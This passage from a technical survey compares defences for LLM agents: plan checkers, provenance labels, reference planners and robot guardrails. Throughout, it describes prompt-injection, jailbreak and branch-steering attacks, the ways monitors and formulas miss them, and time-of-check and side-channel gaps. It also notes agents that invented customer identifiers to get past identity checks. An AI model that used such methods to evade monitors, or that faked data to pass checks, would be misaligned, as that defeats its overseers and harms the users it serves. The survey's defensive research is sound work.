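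1. A program parses the plan into tool calls, assignments, branches and loops, and turns these into a finite-state model, a map of every point the plan can reach and every move between them.
2. It labels each value with its provenance, a record of which source it came from. There are four levels, from trusted through user and untrusted to the output of the quarantined model. A value computed from several others takes the least trusted of their labels.
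3. nuXmv, a model checker, searches the map for any route that violates a rule.
4. If it finds one, CaMeLoT describes that route to the privileged model in ordinary language and asks for a repair.

The rules are in computation tree logic, a notation for statements about all the ways a process might unfold. **AG** means "at every point on every route", **AF** means "eventually, on every route", and **A**[*x* **U** *y*] means that on every route *x* holds until *y* does. Three rules show what the notation can express:

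- **AG**(send message ⇒ recipient trusted). The agent may send a message only to an address that came from a trusted source.
- **A**[¬isolate computer **U** computer confirmed]. The agent may not isolate a computer until it has confirmed which one is affected.
- **AG**(create ticket ⇒ **AF**(resolve ticket ∨ escalate ticket)). Whenever the agent opens an incident ticket, it must later resolve it or pass it on.

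CaMeL already covers the first rule, because it can test at the moment of sending where the address came from. The last rule is about the future and doesn't fit naturally into a check on a single call.

Nikolaou and colleagues tested such rules by writing seven for the security agent, along with a plan that broke each one. CaMeLoT caught all seven plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers chose the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the comparison shows what the notation adds but gives little evidence of how often real plans break rules.

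A second experiment measured how much of CaMeL's protection can move to the planning stage. CaMeLoT could fully reproduce 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies for the AgentDojo benchmark. Most of the others depend on facts that exist only at run time, such as who can currently read a shared file. Nikolaou and colleagues then ran both systems on the benchmark's 97 tasks, using Claude Haiku 4.5. In 22 cases the plan didn't do what the user wanted, whichever system checked it. On the other 75, the two systems agreed 59 times, allowing 42 plans and blocking 17.

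That experiment included no injections, so it can't provide an attack success rate, and every blocked plan came from an honest request. CaMeLoT blocked 24 of the 75 plans and CaMeL blocked 26. Not all of these blocks were checking errors, since some requests require the agent to act on text that an outsider could have written, and Nikolaou and colleagues had mostly switched off the repair step. Still, blocking about a third of honest requests would be hard for most users to accept.

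CaMeLoT blocks some programs because it checks them before they run. If it can't determine in advance whether a value will be trustworthy, it treats the value as untrusted. For example, the earlier program sends Bob a document at the address in the meeting notes. Under the rule about trusted recipients, CaMeLoT would reject this program even if nobody had tampered with the notes, because the address comes from the quarantined model. CaMeL can apply a looser rule that allows the email if the recipient may already read the document, because it checks while the program runs, when the document's permitted readers are known.

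CaMeLoT's map also leaves out the conditions on branches and treats every branch as possible. For the airline, CaMeLoT could confirm that a plan checks for flown flights before cancelling, but not that it cancels only if the check passes. Soteria can confirm both because it keeps each branch's condition as a known fact when it checks the steps that follow. But CaMeLoT accepts plans with loops, which Soteria rejects because its verifier works only on plans that never return to an earlier step.

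A plan can satisfy every security rule and still fail to do what the user asked, for example because it does nothing. So CaMeLoT can also derive rules from the request. A language model chooses from ten templates, such as "after *a*, *b* must remain possible", and ordinary code turns the choice into a formula. The model identified exactly the right set of required changes in 85 of the 97 tasks. When Nikolaou and colleagues instead let models write the formulas directly, the number of tasks with entirely usable formulas ranged from 12 for GPT-4.1 nano to 96 for Haiku 4.5.

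### A reference plan that never saw the attack

PlanGuard compares the agent's actions with a plan. It needs no written policy, only a trusted user. Gong and Deng (2026), in *PlanGuard*, leave the agent as it is, reading web pages and emails and choosing its own actions. Alongside it they run a separate planner that reads only the user's instruction and the tool definitions. The planner produces a reference set of the actions the request should need. When the agent proposes an action, PlanGuard does the following:

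1. If the tool and its arguments exactly match an action in the set, the action runs.
2. If the tool isn't in the set at all, PlanGuard blocks the action.
3. If the tool is in the set but the arguments differ, a language model decides. It reads the user's instruction, the reference set, the proposed action and the reasoning the agent gave for it.

The last step is needed because two models seldom write the same value identically. The planner might write "last_week" where the agent writes "lastweek", and an exact comparison would flag the difference as an attack.

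Gong and Deng tested this on InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 prompt injections, with DeepSeek-V3.2 in every role. They told the agent to carry out any command it found in a tool result, so that the model's own resistance to injections wouldn't hide the guardrail's effect. PlanGuard cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 72.8% to zero. Exact matching alone also stopped every attack, but it wrongly blocked 27% of legitimate actions in one half of the benchmark and 38% in the other. Adding the language model lowered the overall false-positive rate to 1.49%.

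InjecAgent's design probably helps explain the zero. It has 17 tools for users' requests and 62 for attackers' goals, so most attacks probably call for a tool that the user's request doesn't involve. A list of permitted tools is enough to stop those attacks. Attacks that use a permitted tool with the wrong arguments are harder to stop, and PlanGuard uses a language model to check for them.

Gong and Deng correctly point out that no web page can influence the reference set. But the agent has read the web page, and the model in the last step reads the agent's action and reasoning, so an attacker who has influenced the agent can influence some of what that model reads. Gong and Deng argue that this would be difficult to exploit in practice, partly because tools reject malformed arguments, but they didn't test it. Their argument needs an experiment because adaptive attacks have broken many defences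 that looked perfect against static ones.

The isolated planner also lacks information. If the user says "pay the bill in the email", the planner can predict a payment but not the amount or the payee, a limit Gong and Deng acknowledge. The reference is an unordered set, so PlanGuard doesn't check the order of actions. Under the published procedure, a payment that matched the set once would match again if repeated.

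*ActGuard* tries to avoid the shortage of information by planning one step ahead. Each time the agent chooses an action, it also predicts which tools it might reasonably use next, and the guardrail compares the next action with that prediction. The guardrail doesn't automatically block a mismatched action, because the agent may have good reason to change course. The prediction is better informed than PlanGuard's, but the model making it has read the earlier tool results. A malicious instruction in the newest result arrives too late to affect the prediction for the next step, but one in an earlier result could have affected it.

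### When the planner has been jailbroken

CaMeLoT and PlanGuard are designed for trusted users. When a robot takes spoken or typed commands, the user may be the attacker, and the attacker's words go directly to the planner. In *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) accept that the planner may be jailbroken and rely on how the rules are written for protection.

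RoboGuard starts with a few general rules, such as not harming anyone, and a description of what the robot can do. As it works, the robot keeps a map of the places and objects around it. A second language model receives the rules, the description and the map, but never the user's commands. It works out what the rules mean in that place and writes the result in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about a single sequence of events. If the map has a hazardous area in region 2, the model might write a formula meaning that the robot never goes to region 2.

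An ordinary program joins the formulas with "and" and converts them into an automaton, a machine that moves from state to state as it reads the planned actions in order. If the automaton ends in a permitted state, the robot carries out the plan. If not, RoboGuard substitutes behaviour that satisfies the formulas. It repeats the process as the map changes. In one test on a real robot, a jailbroken planner directed the robot to find a person and collide with them. RoboGuard let the robot explore because the map contained nobody to protect. Once the robot saw someone, the second model wrote a rule against driving into them, and the program enforced it.

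Ravichandran and colleagues tested seven harmful behaviours, such as blocking an emergency exit, with ten wordings of each in three simulated environments. The planner and RoboGuard both used GPT-4o. An automated jailbreak got the unguarded planner to produce a harmful plan 92.3% of the time, and RoboGuard reduced this to 2.3%. They also tested RoboGuard against adaptive attacks, which few studies of other plan checkers have done. These attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time when the attacker could see only the guardrail's inputs and outputs, and 5.2% when it could also see the map and the formulas. The robot still completed all ten safe tasks, but ten is too few to measure false alarms.

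A theorem shows that the robot's behaviour will satisfy the formulas, whatever the planner proposes. The harmful plans that got through must therefore have satisfied formulas that the second model had left incomplete. In some tests, for example, that model had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. When Ravichandran and colleagues had it write formulas without first writing out its reasoning, the success rate of attacks in one environment rose from 4.3% to 12.8%.

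Later tests by other groups have been less favourable. In *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots*, Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2026) ran RoboGuard against 70 attacks. Four succeeded (5.7%), rising to seven (10%) when the attacker could see the formulas and revise its requests. These counts are too small to contradict the original figures. Taheri and colleagues found that every harmful plan that got through did so because a formula was wrong. In one case, the danger was an oven left on with its door open, and the formula forbade the robot to switch the oven off.

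In another example, the attacker wanted a carbon monoxide detector moved to a closet shelf, and a formula required the detector to end up there. A model that never sees the user's command should have had no reason to mention the shelf, so this version may not have been isolated as well as the original.

RoboGuard also did badly when a request mixed harmless and harmful parts, where the correct response is to do the harmless part and leave out the rest. On 97 longer instructions, most of them mixed, it handled 16.5% correctly. A competing system by Taheri and colleagues, which judges each part of a request separately before planning, handled 83.5% correctly.

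In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that attacks in a household simulator caused the intended harm in 47.7% of runs without a guardrail and 23.9% with RoboGuard. They attribute the drop to RoboGuard making the agent plan again. But RoboGuard intervened in only 18% of the runs, so its interventions can explain at most 18 of the almost 24 percentage points. Something else in the set-up must have contributed. RoboGuard also added about 7.6 seconds per task, presumably nearly all spent writing formulas.

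In the same study, a stricter guardrail called RoboSafe, which tests each movement just before the robot makes it, cut the harm to 5.8%. But it also stopped 91% of safe instructions.

### What an attacker can reach

The four systems can be compared by tracing where an attacker's text could go.

| System | Who writes the plan | What the writer has read | What an attacker could influence in the checker's input |
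| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soteria | A planner model | Policy, tool definitions, customer's request | The plan and, at run time, tool results |
| CaMeLoT | CaMeL's privileged model | User's request, tool descriptions | Nothing, if the user is honest |
| PlanGuard | An isolated planner writes the reference set, and the agent chooses its own actions | Planner: user's request and tool definitions. Agent: untrusted content as well | The agent's action and its reasoning |
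| RoboGuard | The robot's planner | The attacker's commands | The plan, and the map if the attacker can alter the surroundings |

An entry in the last column matters most if a language model reads it. RoboGuard's automaton reads a plan that an attacker may have dictated, but it only compares action names with a formula, so persuasive wording has no effect on it. The same is true of Soteria's verifier and monitor. PlanGuard is the only one of the four in which a language model makes the final decision after reading text from an agent that the attacker may control.

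RoboGuard also relies on a language model for a sensitive step, writing the rules while the robot is running. A model also writes Soteria's rules, but people correct them before the system serves any customers. That works for an airline because its policy rarely changes. A robot enters new rooms all day, and nobody could approve a new set of formulas for each one.

The dishonest customer is the airline's main reason to check plans against fixed rules instead of using PlanGuard. PlanGuard would build its reference set from the customer's request, so the set would include the cancellation that the policy forbids. Rules the airline fixed in advance don't depend on what the customer wants. Nikolaou and colleagues came close to testing this with CaMeLoT, even though they assume an honest user. In one run, the user said time was short and told the agent to skip the approval and isolate the computer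 at once. The privileged model wrote a plan that did so, and the model checker rejected it.

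## What plan checking cannot guarantee

The model checker rejected the plan that skipped the approval, but it would have passed the same plan if nobody had written a rule requiring approval. Verification shows only that a plan satisfies particular formulas, given particular assumptions about its tools and data.

### Rules that don't match the policy

Suppose the airline's formula requires a flown-flight check before every cancellation, but its author forgot to require that the check and the cancellation name the same booking. A plan that checks one booking and cancels another would pass. An agent would seldom mix up two bookings by accident, but a customer with one unused ticket and one partly flown ticket could try to cause the mix-up every time.

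An author can also leave out a rule, and some rules are hard to formalise, such as the one about whether travel insurance covers the customer's reason for cancelling. When He and colleagues compared their formulas with the airline's policy clause by clause, they looked only for rules that govern changes to data and that a program can enforce from the record of tool calls. Their comparison would not cover a rule about what the agent may tell a customer.

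Language models make errors when they translate rules into formulas, and these errors are easy to miss because a valid formula can differ in meaning from the original rule. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* cites a benchmark on which 96.1% of GPT-4o's translations into a formal planning language were valid but only 24.8% were correct. The best model trained for the task reached 34.2%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current models probably do better, but the gap hasn't disappeared. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) tested systems that translate mathematical statements into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Lean accepted 87.2% of the statements from the researchers' own agent, and 57.7% had the right meaning. Showing the agent Lean's error messages raised both figures, but nearly half of the additional statements Lean accepted were still wrong. Company policy differs from mathematics, but the same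 problem could arise in any system that has a model repair its rules until a program accepts them.

The best remedy is for people to review the rules, with some help from models. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* splits the policy into numbered requirements and links each one to the rules that encode it, which exposes missing rules and rules with no basis in the policy. A model that hasn't seen the policy then describes each rule in ordinary language, and comparing these descriptions with the original can reveal changes in meaning. This took a few hours of human work for each set of tasks, which is a small effort for an airline but not for a company with hundreds of tools. Reviewers may also disagree about what a policy means. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) notes that two people who labelled the same policy sentences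 sometimes chose different types of rule.

Errors in the rules matter for both accidental violations and attacks, but tests with honest requests measure only how often those errors cause accidental violations. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes adversarial testing of the whole process, from translating the rules to enforcing them, as "systematically absent". Only one of the seven verification and enforcement systems it compares was explicitly tested against attackers. A later search found 11 relevant papers that the review had missed. The RoboGuard tests described earlier are a partial exception to this lack of adversarial testing.

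### Values that an attacker chose

An agent can follow a plan with the right actions and still use the wrong data. Suppose a user asks an email agent to pay a caterer's invoice. The agent plans to read the email, extract the account number and the amount, and make one payment. If an attacker has put their own account number in the email, the agent will pay the attacker while following the plan.

In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of protection. Control-flow integrity means the agent performs only the actions in its plan, in the order and under the conditions the plan sets. Data-flow security means untrusted data can't manipulate the values in those actions or the conditions that choose between them. Keeping the planner away from untrusted text provides only control-flow integrity.

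Wrong values also occur without an attacker. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* discusses a study of two open models on τ-bench, in which a guardrail blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, partly because they invented customer identifiers to get past identity checks. The review rates this evidence as very weak because it comes from a single study. Checking that every identifier came from a real record, as the in-car harness described earlier does, would address that cause.

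For the invoice, the best remedy is to take the account number from a source that the attacker can't edit. *Trident* (2026) does this with a template, fixed before the agent reads the email, that allows one payment of at most $5,000 to an account in the company's vendor records. The email can then influence only which approved vendor gets paid and, because no trusted record contains the amount, how much they get, up to the cap. The agent also can't pay a new vendor without help.

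An agent can also ask the user for the missing value. Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, tried this in COBRA, a system for agents that operate websites and desktop programs. When a simulated user supplied the missing value, the agent completed 10 of 11 tasks. When the user instead told the agent to use the value on file, it stopped safely every time and completed none. No attack succeeded in either case. Asking places a considerable burden on the user, who does part of the agent's job by looking up the account number.

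### Branches that an attacker can steer

Plans often contain branches because the planner can't see in advance what the agent will find. An airline agent's plan might be to cancel a booking if the airline cancelled the flight, and to refuse otherwise. A verifier can approve both branches, but if a model decides which one applies by reading a remarks field, a false sentence there can lead it to cancel a booking when it should refuse. The model could also make this mistake by misreading an accurate remark, so the limit applies to accidental rule-breaking as well as attacks.

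The problem is worse for agents that work through a screen. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to these agents by having the planner write the whole program before seeing the screen. CaMeL's programs for AgentDojo averaged 4.9 tool calls and 3.7 branches, while those for computer tasks averaged 41.1 calls and 39.7 branches. About half of the steps in the computer-task programs were fallbacks that didn't run on a given attempt. While a program runs, a separate vision model checks conditions such as whether a cookie banner is covering the page, and the results determine which branch runs.

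An attacker who controls part of a page, such as an advertisement, can try to make the vision model answer wrongly. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They tested one defence that compared the screenshot with the page's underlying code and another that asked a second vision model to confirm the answer. Some attacks got past each defence, and stricter settings flagged too much ordinary content.

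COBRA instead has a model restrict each branch before the agent sees any untrusted content, for example by limiting which sites the branch may contact, which operations it may perform and which values it may send. A program then checks outgoing web requests against these restrictions. It doesn't check clicks, because the same click can open a preview on one page and make a payment on another.

In 74 test configurations, attacks succeeded 87.8% of the time against the earlier system and never against COBRA. Zingrillo and colleagues designed the benchmark around the protections that COBRA provides, so COBRA's result is less surprising than it looks. On an outside benchmark, all 14 attacks that misused a permitted site succeeded when COBRA had only a list of permitted sites, and none succeeded when it had a description of each site's operations. Few sites publish such descriptions, and an automated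 crawler produced complete ones for only 18 of 25 website tasks.

The restrictions can also be wrong. Zingrillo and colleagues checked 30 cases by hand and found one set of restrictions that was too loose and one that was too tight. Planning without seeing the screen also reduces what the agent can do. Claude Sonnet 5 completed 51.0% of 361 computer tasks as an ordinary agent and 38.8% when it filled both roles in COBRA, with up to five attempts at each task.

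COBRA doesn't check whether a branch's condition is true. This would be a serious weakness for the airline, where the agent may either cancel or refuse. The plan should read the flight's status from a database field that customers can't edit.

### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

Sometimes the agent has to read something before anyone can know what the task involves. If the user asks it to do whatever Jane's email says, no policy can always tell the user's intentions from an attacker's, as in AgentDojo's banking tasks. *Trident* is meant instead to complete most requests that specify the subject but not the actions, such as finishing the pending tasks in Jane's email about a buffet. A fixed plan cannot handle even these requests, because the actions depend on the email's contents. A fixed plan can also fail when an online service's address changes, an example given in *Architecting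 Secure AI Agents* (2026). Unless the agent can revise its plan, it may repeat the failing call indefinitely.

If a planner reads new documentation or an error message while revising its plan, untrusted text can influence the new plan. Checking the new plan would catch any violation of a written rule, but not an unwanted action that the rules permit. A plan that is fixed only in outline has the same weakness. *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (2026) points out that an injection can still work if a model decides how to carry out each step by looking at the live page. This weakness matters mainly during attacks, since replanning usually helps an agent that is not under attack.

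The best available remedy is to restrict the information the planner receives. *Kaer* (2026), a system for cooperating agents, reports failures to the planner only in a vocabulary fixed before deployment. The planner can use only a fixed set of operations to repair unfinished parts of the plan.

*Trident* puts a number on the restriction. One model reads the untrusted text and answers the planner's questions from a fixed list of possible answers. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information, and a choice among eight carries three. The system charges these bits to a budget *β*, and charges signals such as failed calls to a second budget *σ*. If everything else stays the same, an attacker can choose among at most

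2^(*β* + *σ*)

different courses of events. With ten bits in total, that is 1,024. The researchers proved this bound and had a computer check the proof.

The bound limits how many outcomes an attacker can choose from, but not how bad the worst one is. A single bit is enough to decide whether the agent makes a payment. *Trident* therefore also requires every action to satisfy a policy written by an administrator, which neither the user nor the agent can change. Under attack, agents running on four models completed between 54% and 74% of the 45 tasks that Trident's designers wrote. No tested attack succeeded when a person had to approve unusual actions. This protection depends on the person reading each request carefully, and Anthropic's experiment with testers suggests that people often don't.

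### Changes between the check and the action

A customer asks to cancel shortly before departure, and the agent confirms that nobody has flown. The customer then boards the plane and sends the final confirmation from the air, and the agent cancels the booking. The airline's formula allows this because it requires an earlier check that returned "true" but doesn't limit how old that check can be.

Security engineers call this gap time-of-check to time-of-use. It can lead an agent to break a rule by accident if a conversation runs long, and an attacker can exploit it by choosing when to reply. Althoubi studied accidental cases in code editing, where a file changed after the agent had read it.

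Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for such gaps in 66 AgentDojo tasks that need at least two tool calls. In 56 of them, a later call relied on something that an earlier call had read and that could have changed in between. They tried three countermeasures with GPT-4o:

1. Rewriting the user's request to encourage fresh checks reduced the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53.
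2. An automatic monitor, which looked for risky pairs of tools, detected 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's reference solutions and 14% of those the agent produced.
3. Combining the check and the action into one tool shortened the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07 seconds on the messaging tasks.

Together, the countermeasures reduced the share of runs with a vulnerable sequence from 12% to 8%. These figures count opportunities for attack, not successful attacks, and even a short gap leaves such an opportunity.

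The airline can do better because it owns the database. Its cancellation tool can check the flight's status and cancel the booking in a single transaction, so nothing can change in between. This takes some engineering work for each tool. An agent that shops on other companies' websites can check and act in one transaction only if the site supports it. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), later work found the same weakness in ten open-source browser agents. The review found only two papers on the subject.

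### Permitted steps that add up to harm

An email agent might be allowed to read a confidential report, summarise documents and write to people outside the company. Each permission is reasonable on its own, but together they let the agent send outsiders a summary of the report. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ChainCaps*, call this permission laundering. An attacker could arrange it, but it can also happen without one. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) treats the combination as the threat, since an agent can combine permitted calls to do something no policy's author meant to allow.

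A plan checker can catch the leak if somebody has written a rule about it. Jiang and colleagues label every piece of data with the places it may go, so rule writers don't have to foresee each combination. They combine the labels as FIDES combines its lists of permitted readers. This works only if each tool's description is accurate and all the data passes through the program that keeps the labels. *AGATE* (2026) warns that a command can start other programs whose effects the harness never observes.

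Harm can also build up over separate sessions. Suppose the airline lets its agent give a customer one goodwill voucher per conversation. A customer who opens ten conversations gets ten vouchers, and each plan passes because it contains only one. A record of earlier calls, like the one Soteria's monitor keeps, doesn't help if it resets with each conversation. A customer who contacts the airline repeatedly about the same delay could also receive several vouchers by accident.

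The remedy is to keep the total in the customer's account and have the voucher tool enforce the limit. But somebody has to foresee which totals matter, and a limit can affect people with a good reason to exceed it, such as a parent booking for a large family. A person with several accounts can still get around the limit.

### Requests and answers that no action rule covers

CaMeL, PlanGuard and *Trident* all trust the user's request, so they don't treat a dishonest customer as an attacker. Tallam and Miller note that even an honest employee could receive an attacker's message through phishing or chat and give it to an agent as a request. They propose scanning requests for suspicious phrases and links, which takes little compute but has the same weakness as other input filters.

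Rules that the user can't change, such as the airline's rule about flown trips or *Trident*'s administrator policy, give stronger protection. But the agent can't make sensible exceptions to them, so an employee has to handle those cases.

Checking a plan against rules about actions cannot prevent harm that comes from what the agent writes. Suppose a user asks for a summary of the day's email, and one message falsely says that a supplier has changed its bank details. The plan is to read the messages and display a summary, which is what the user asked for. If the summary repeats the claim as fact, the user may personally send money to the wrong account. The agent could also cause this harm by accident if it misreads a genuine message.

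Tallam and Miller suggest having a model inspect the agent's answers for suspicious instructions and links. This may catch an odd instruction, but a plausible false statement looks like any other sentence. Zingrillo and colleagues found a similar limit when they tested COBRA. Two attacks depended only on the meaning of a comment that the agent was allowed to post, so no check on web requests could distinguish a harmful comment from a harmless one. A safer design would show who made each important claim and link to the original message, but users would then have to check the claims that matter, which would use up some of the time the summary saved.

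### What a monitor can enforce in principle

Better rules would close some of these gaps, but any program that watches an agent and blocks its actions has a limit that Fred Schneider described in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000). (He is not Bruce Schneier, who contrasted reliable and secure software.) Schneider considered monitors that observe a system one step at a time and stop it when it is about to break a rule. Such a monitor has no information about the future or about what the system would have done in other circumstances.

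Let *S* be the set of all runs that a system could produce. Schneider showed that a monitor can enforce a policy only if it has the form

for every run *r* in *S*, *p*(*r*) is true

where *p* is a test that looks at one run alone. The test must also fail at some definite step, after which nothing the system does could put things right. These conditions restrict monitors to safety properties, which say that something bad never happens. "Send no message after reading a file" qualifies. "Resolve every ticket eventually", a liveness property, does not. Later designs, which Basin (2012) describes, can also insert or suppress actions, so they can enforce somewhat more.

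Information flow is beyond these monitors for a different reason. Suppose a stranger asks an email agent whether its user is free at three o'clock, and the agent answers "no". If the answer came from the calendar, the stranger has learned something private. If the agent says "no" to every stranger, they have learned nothing. The record of one run can't settle this, even if it shows that the agent opened the calendar, because the question is what the agent would have said had the calendar been empty. The strict form of the rule, called noninterference, compares pairs of runs:

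for all runs *r* and *r′* in *S*, if sent(*r*) = sent(*r′*), then seen(*r*) = seen(*r′*)

Here "sent" means everything the stranger sends to the agent, and "seen" means everything the stranger can observe. The user's private data may differ between the two runs. Because the property compares two runs, no test on a single run can express it.

Schneider's result doesn't fully apply to plan verification, because a program that analyses all possible runs in advance isn't a monitor in his sense. This lets CaMeLoT require that an agent eventually resolve a ticket. But a plan usually includes calls to a language model, and because the verifier can't predict the model's answers, it has to allow for every possible one. Once the agent departs from its plan, only the monitor can still check its actions.

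Provenance tracking checks whether the agent computed its reply from private data. A monitor can determine this, but it cannot determine whether different private data would have changed the reply, which is the test for information flow. Schneider observed that monitors said to prevent information flow actually enforce a stricter rule of this kind. The stricter rule blocks some harmless actions. For example, if the agent reads the calendar and then gives its standard "no", the label on the calendar may still block the reply.

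Provenance tracking can also be too lenient. Labels usually follow values from one tool to the next, but information can travel without any labelled value. An agent that sends one notification for each of a customer's bookings reveals how many there are, even if the notifications are blank. Tallam and Miller list the number of repeated actions, the presence of an error message and the time a task takes as such side channels. They suggest capping or combining repeated actions, handling success and failure in the same way, and making sensitive steps take a constant time. Each of these measures makes the agent slower or more limited. Side channels matter mainly for attacks, because somebody has to be watching for the signal.

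A stricter tracker would label every action that follows a decision based on private or untrusted data. In an ordinary program, the two sides of a branch eventually rejoin, and the tracker can then drop the label. An agent keeps making decisions based on everything it has read, so the labels accumulate until the agent can do almost nothing. *Trident* uses its information budgets to avoid this.

Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, argues that noninterference is the wrong standard for a useful agent, since a calendar assistant, for example, is supposed to tell people when its user is free. Dongol compares the agent with an imaginary version that has the same plan and the same monitor but never obeys instructions in untrusted text. The agent counts as secure if an attacker can learn nothing from it that they couldn't learn from the imaginary version. This test allows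 the agent to send the calendar to someone who could have got it by requesting a meeting, but not to send a password-reset code.

Dongol proved that an agent passes if the monitor permanently removes every tool that an injection could use by the time the agent first encounters untrusted text. The theorem assumes, among other things, that each injection triggers a single call and that the attacker can't see the exact timing of the agent's actions. If the attacker can see the timing, even approving the exact wording of each message may not be enough. In one of Dongol's examples, the user approves the exact wording of a reply, and an injection makes the agent try to send a private value in its place. The monitor allows this only if the two texts are identical, so the attacker never receives unapproved text. But if the reply arrives one step early, the attacker can tell that the private value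 matched it.

Dongol's test doesn't count the lost tools as a failure, because the imaginary version loses them too. Even a monitor that blocked every action would pass, so an operator has to measure separately how many tasks the agent can still complete.
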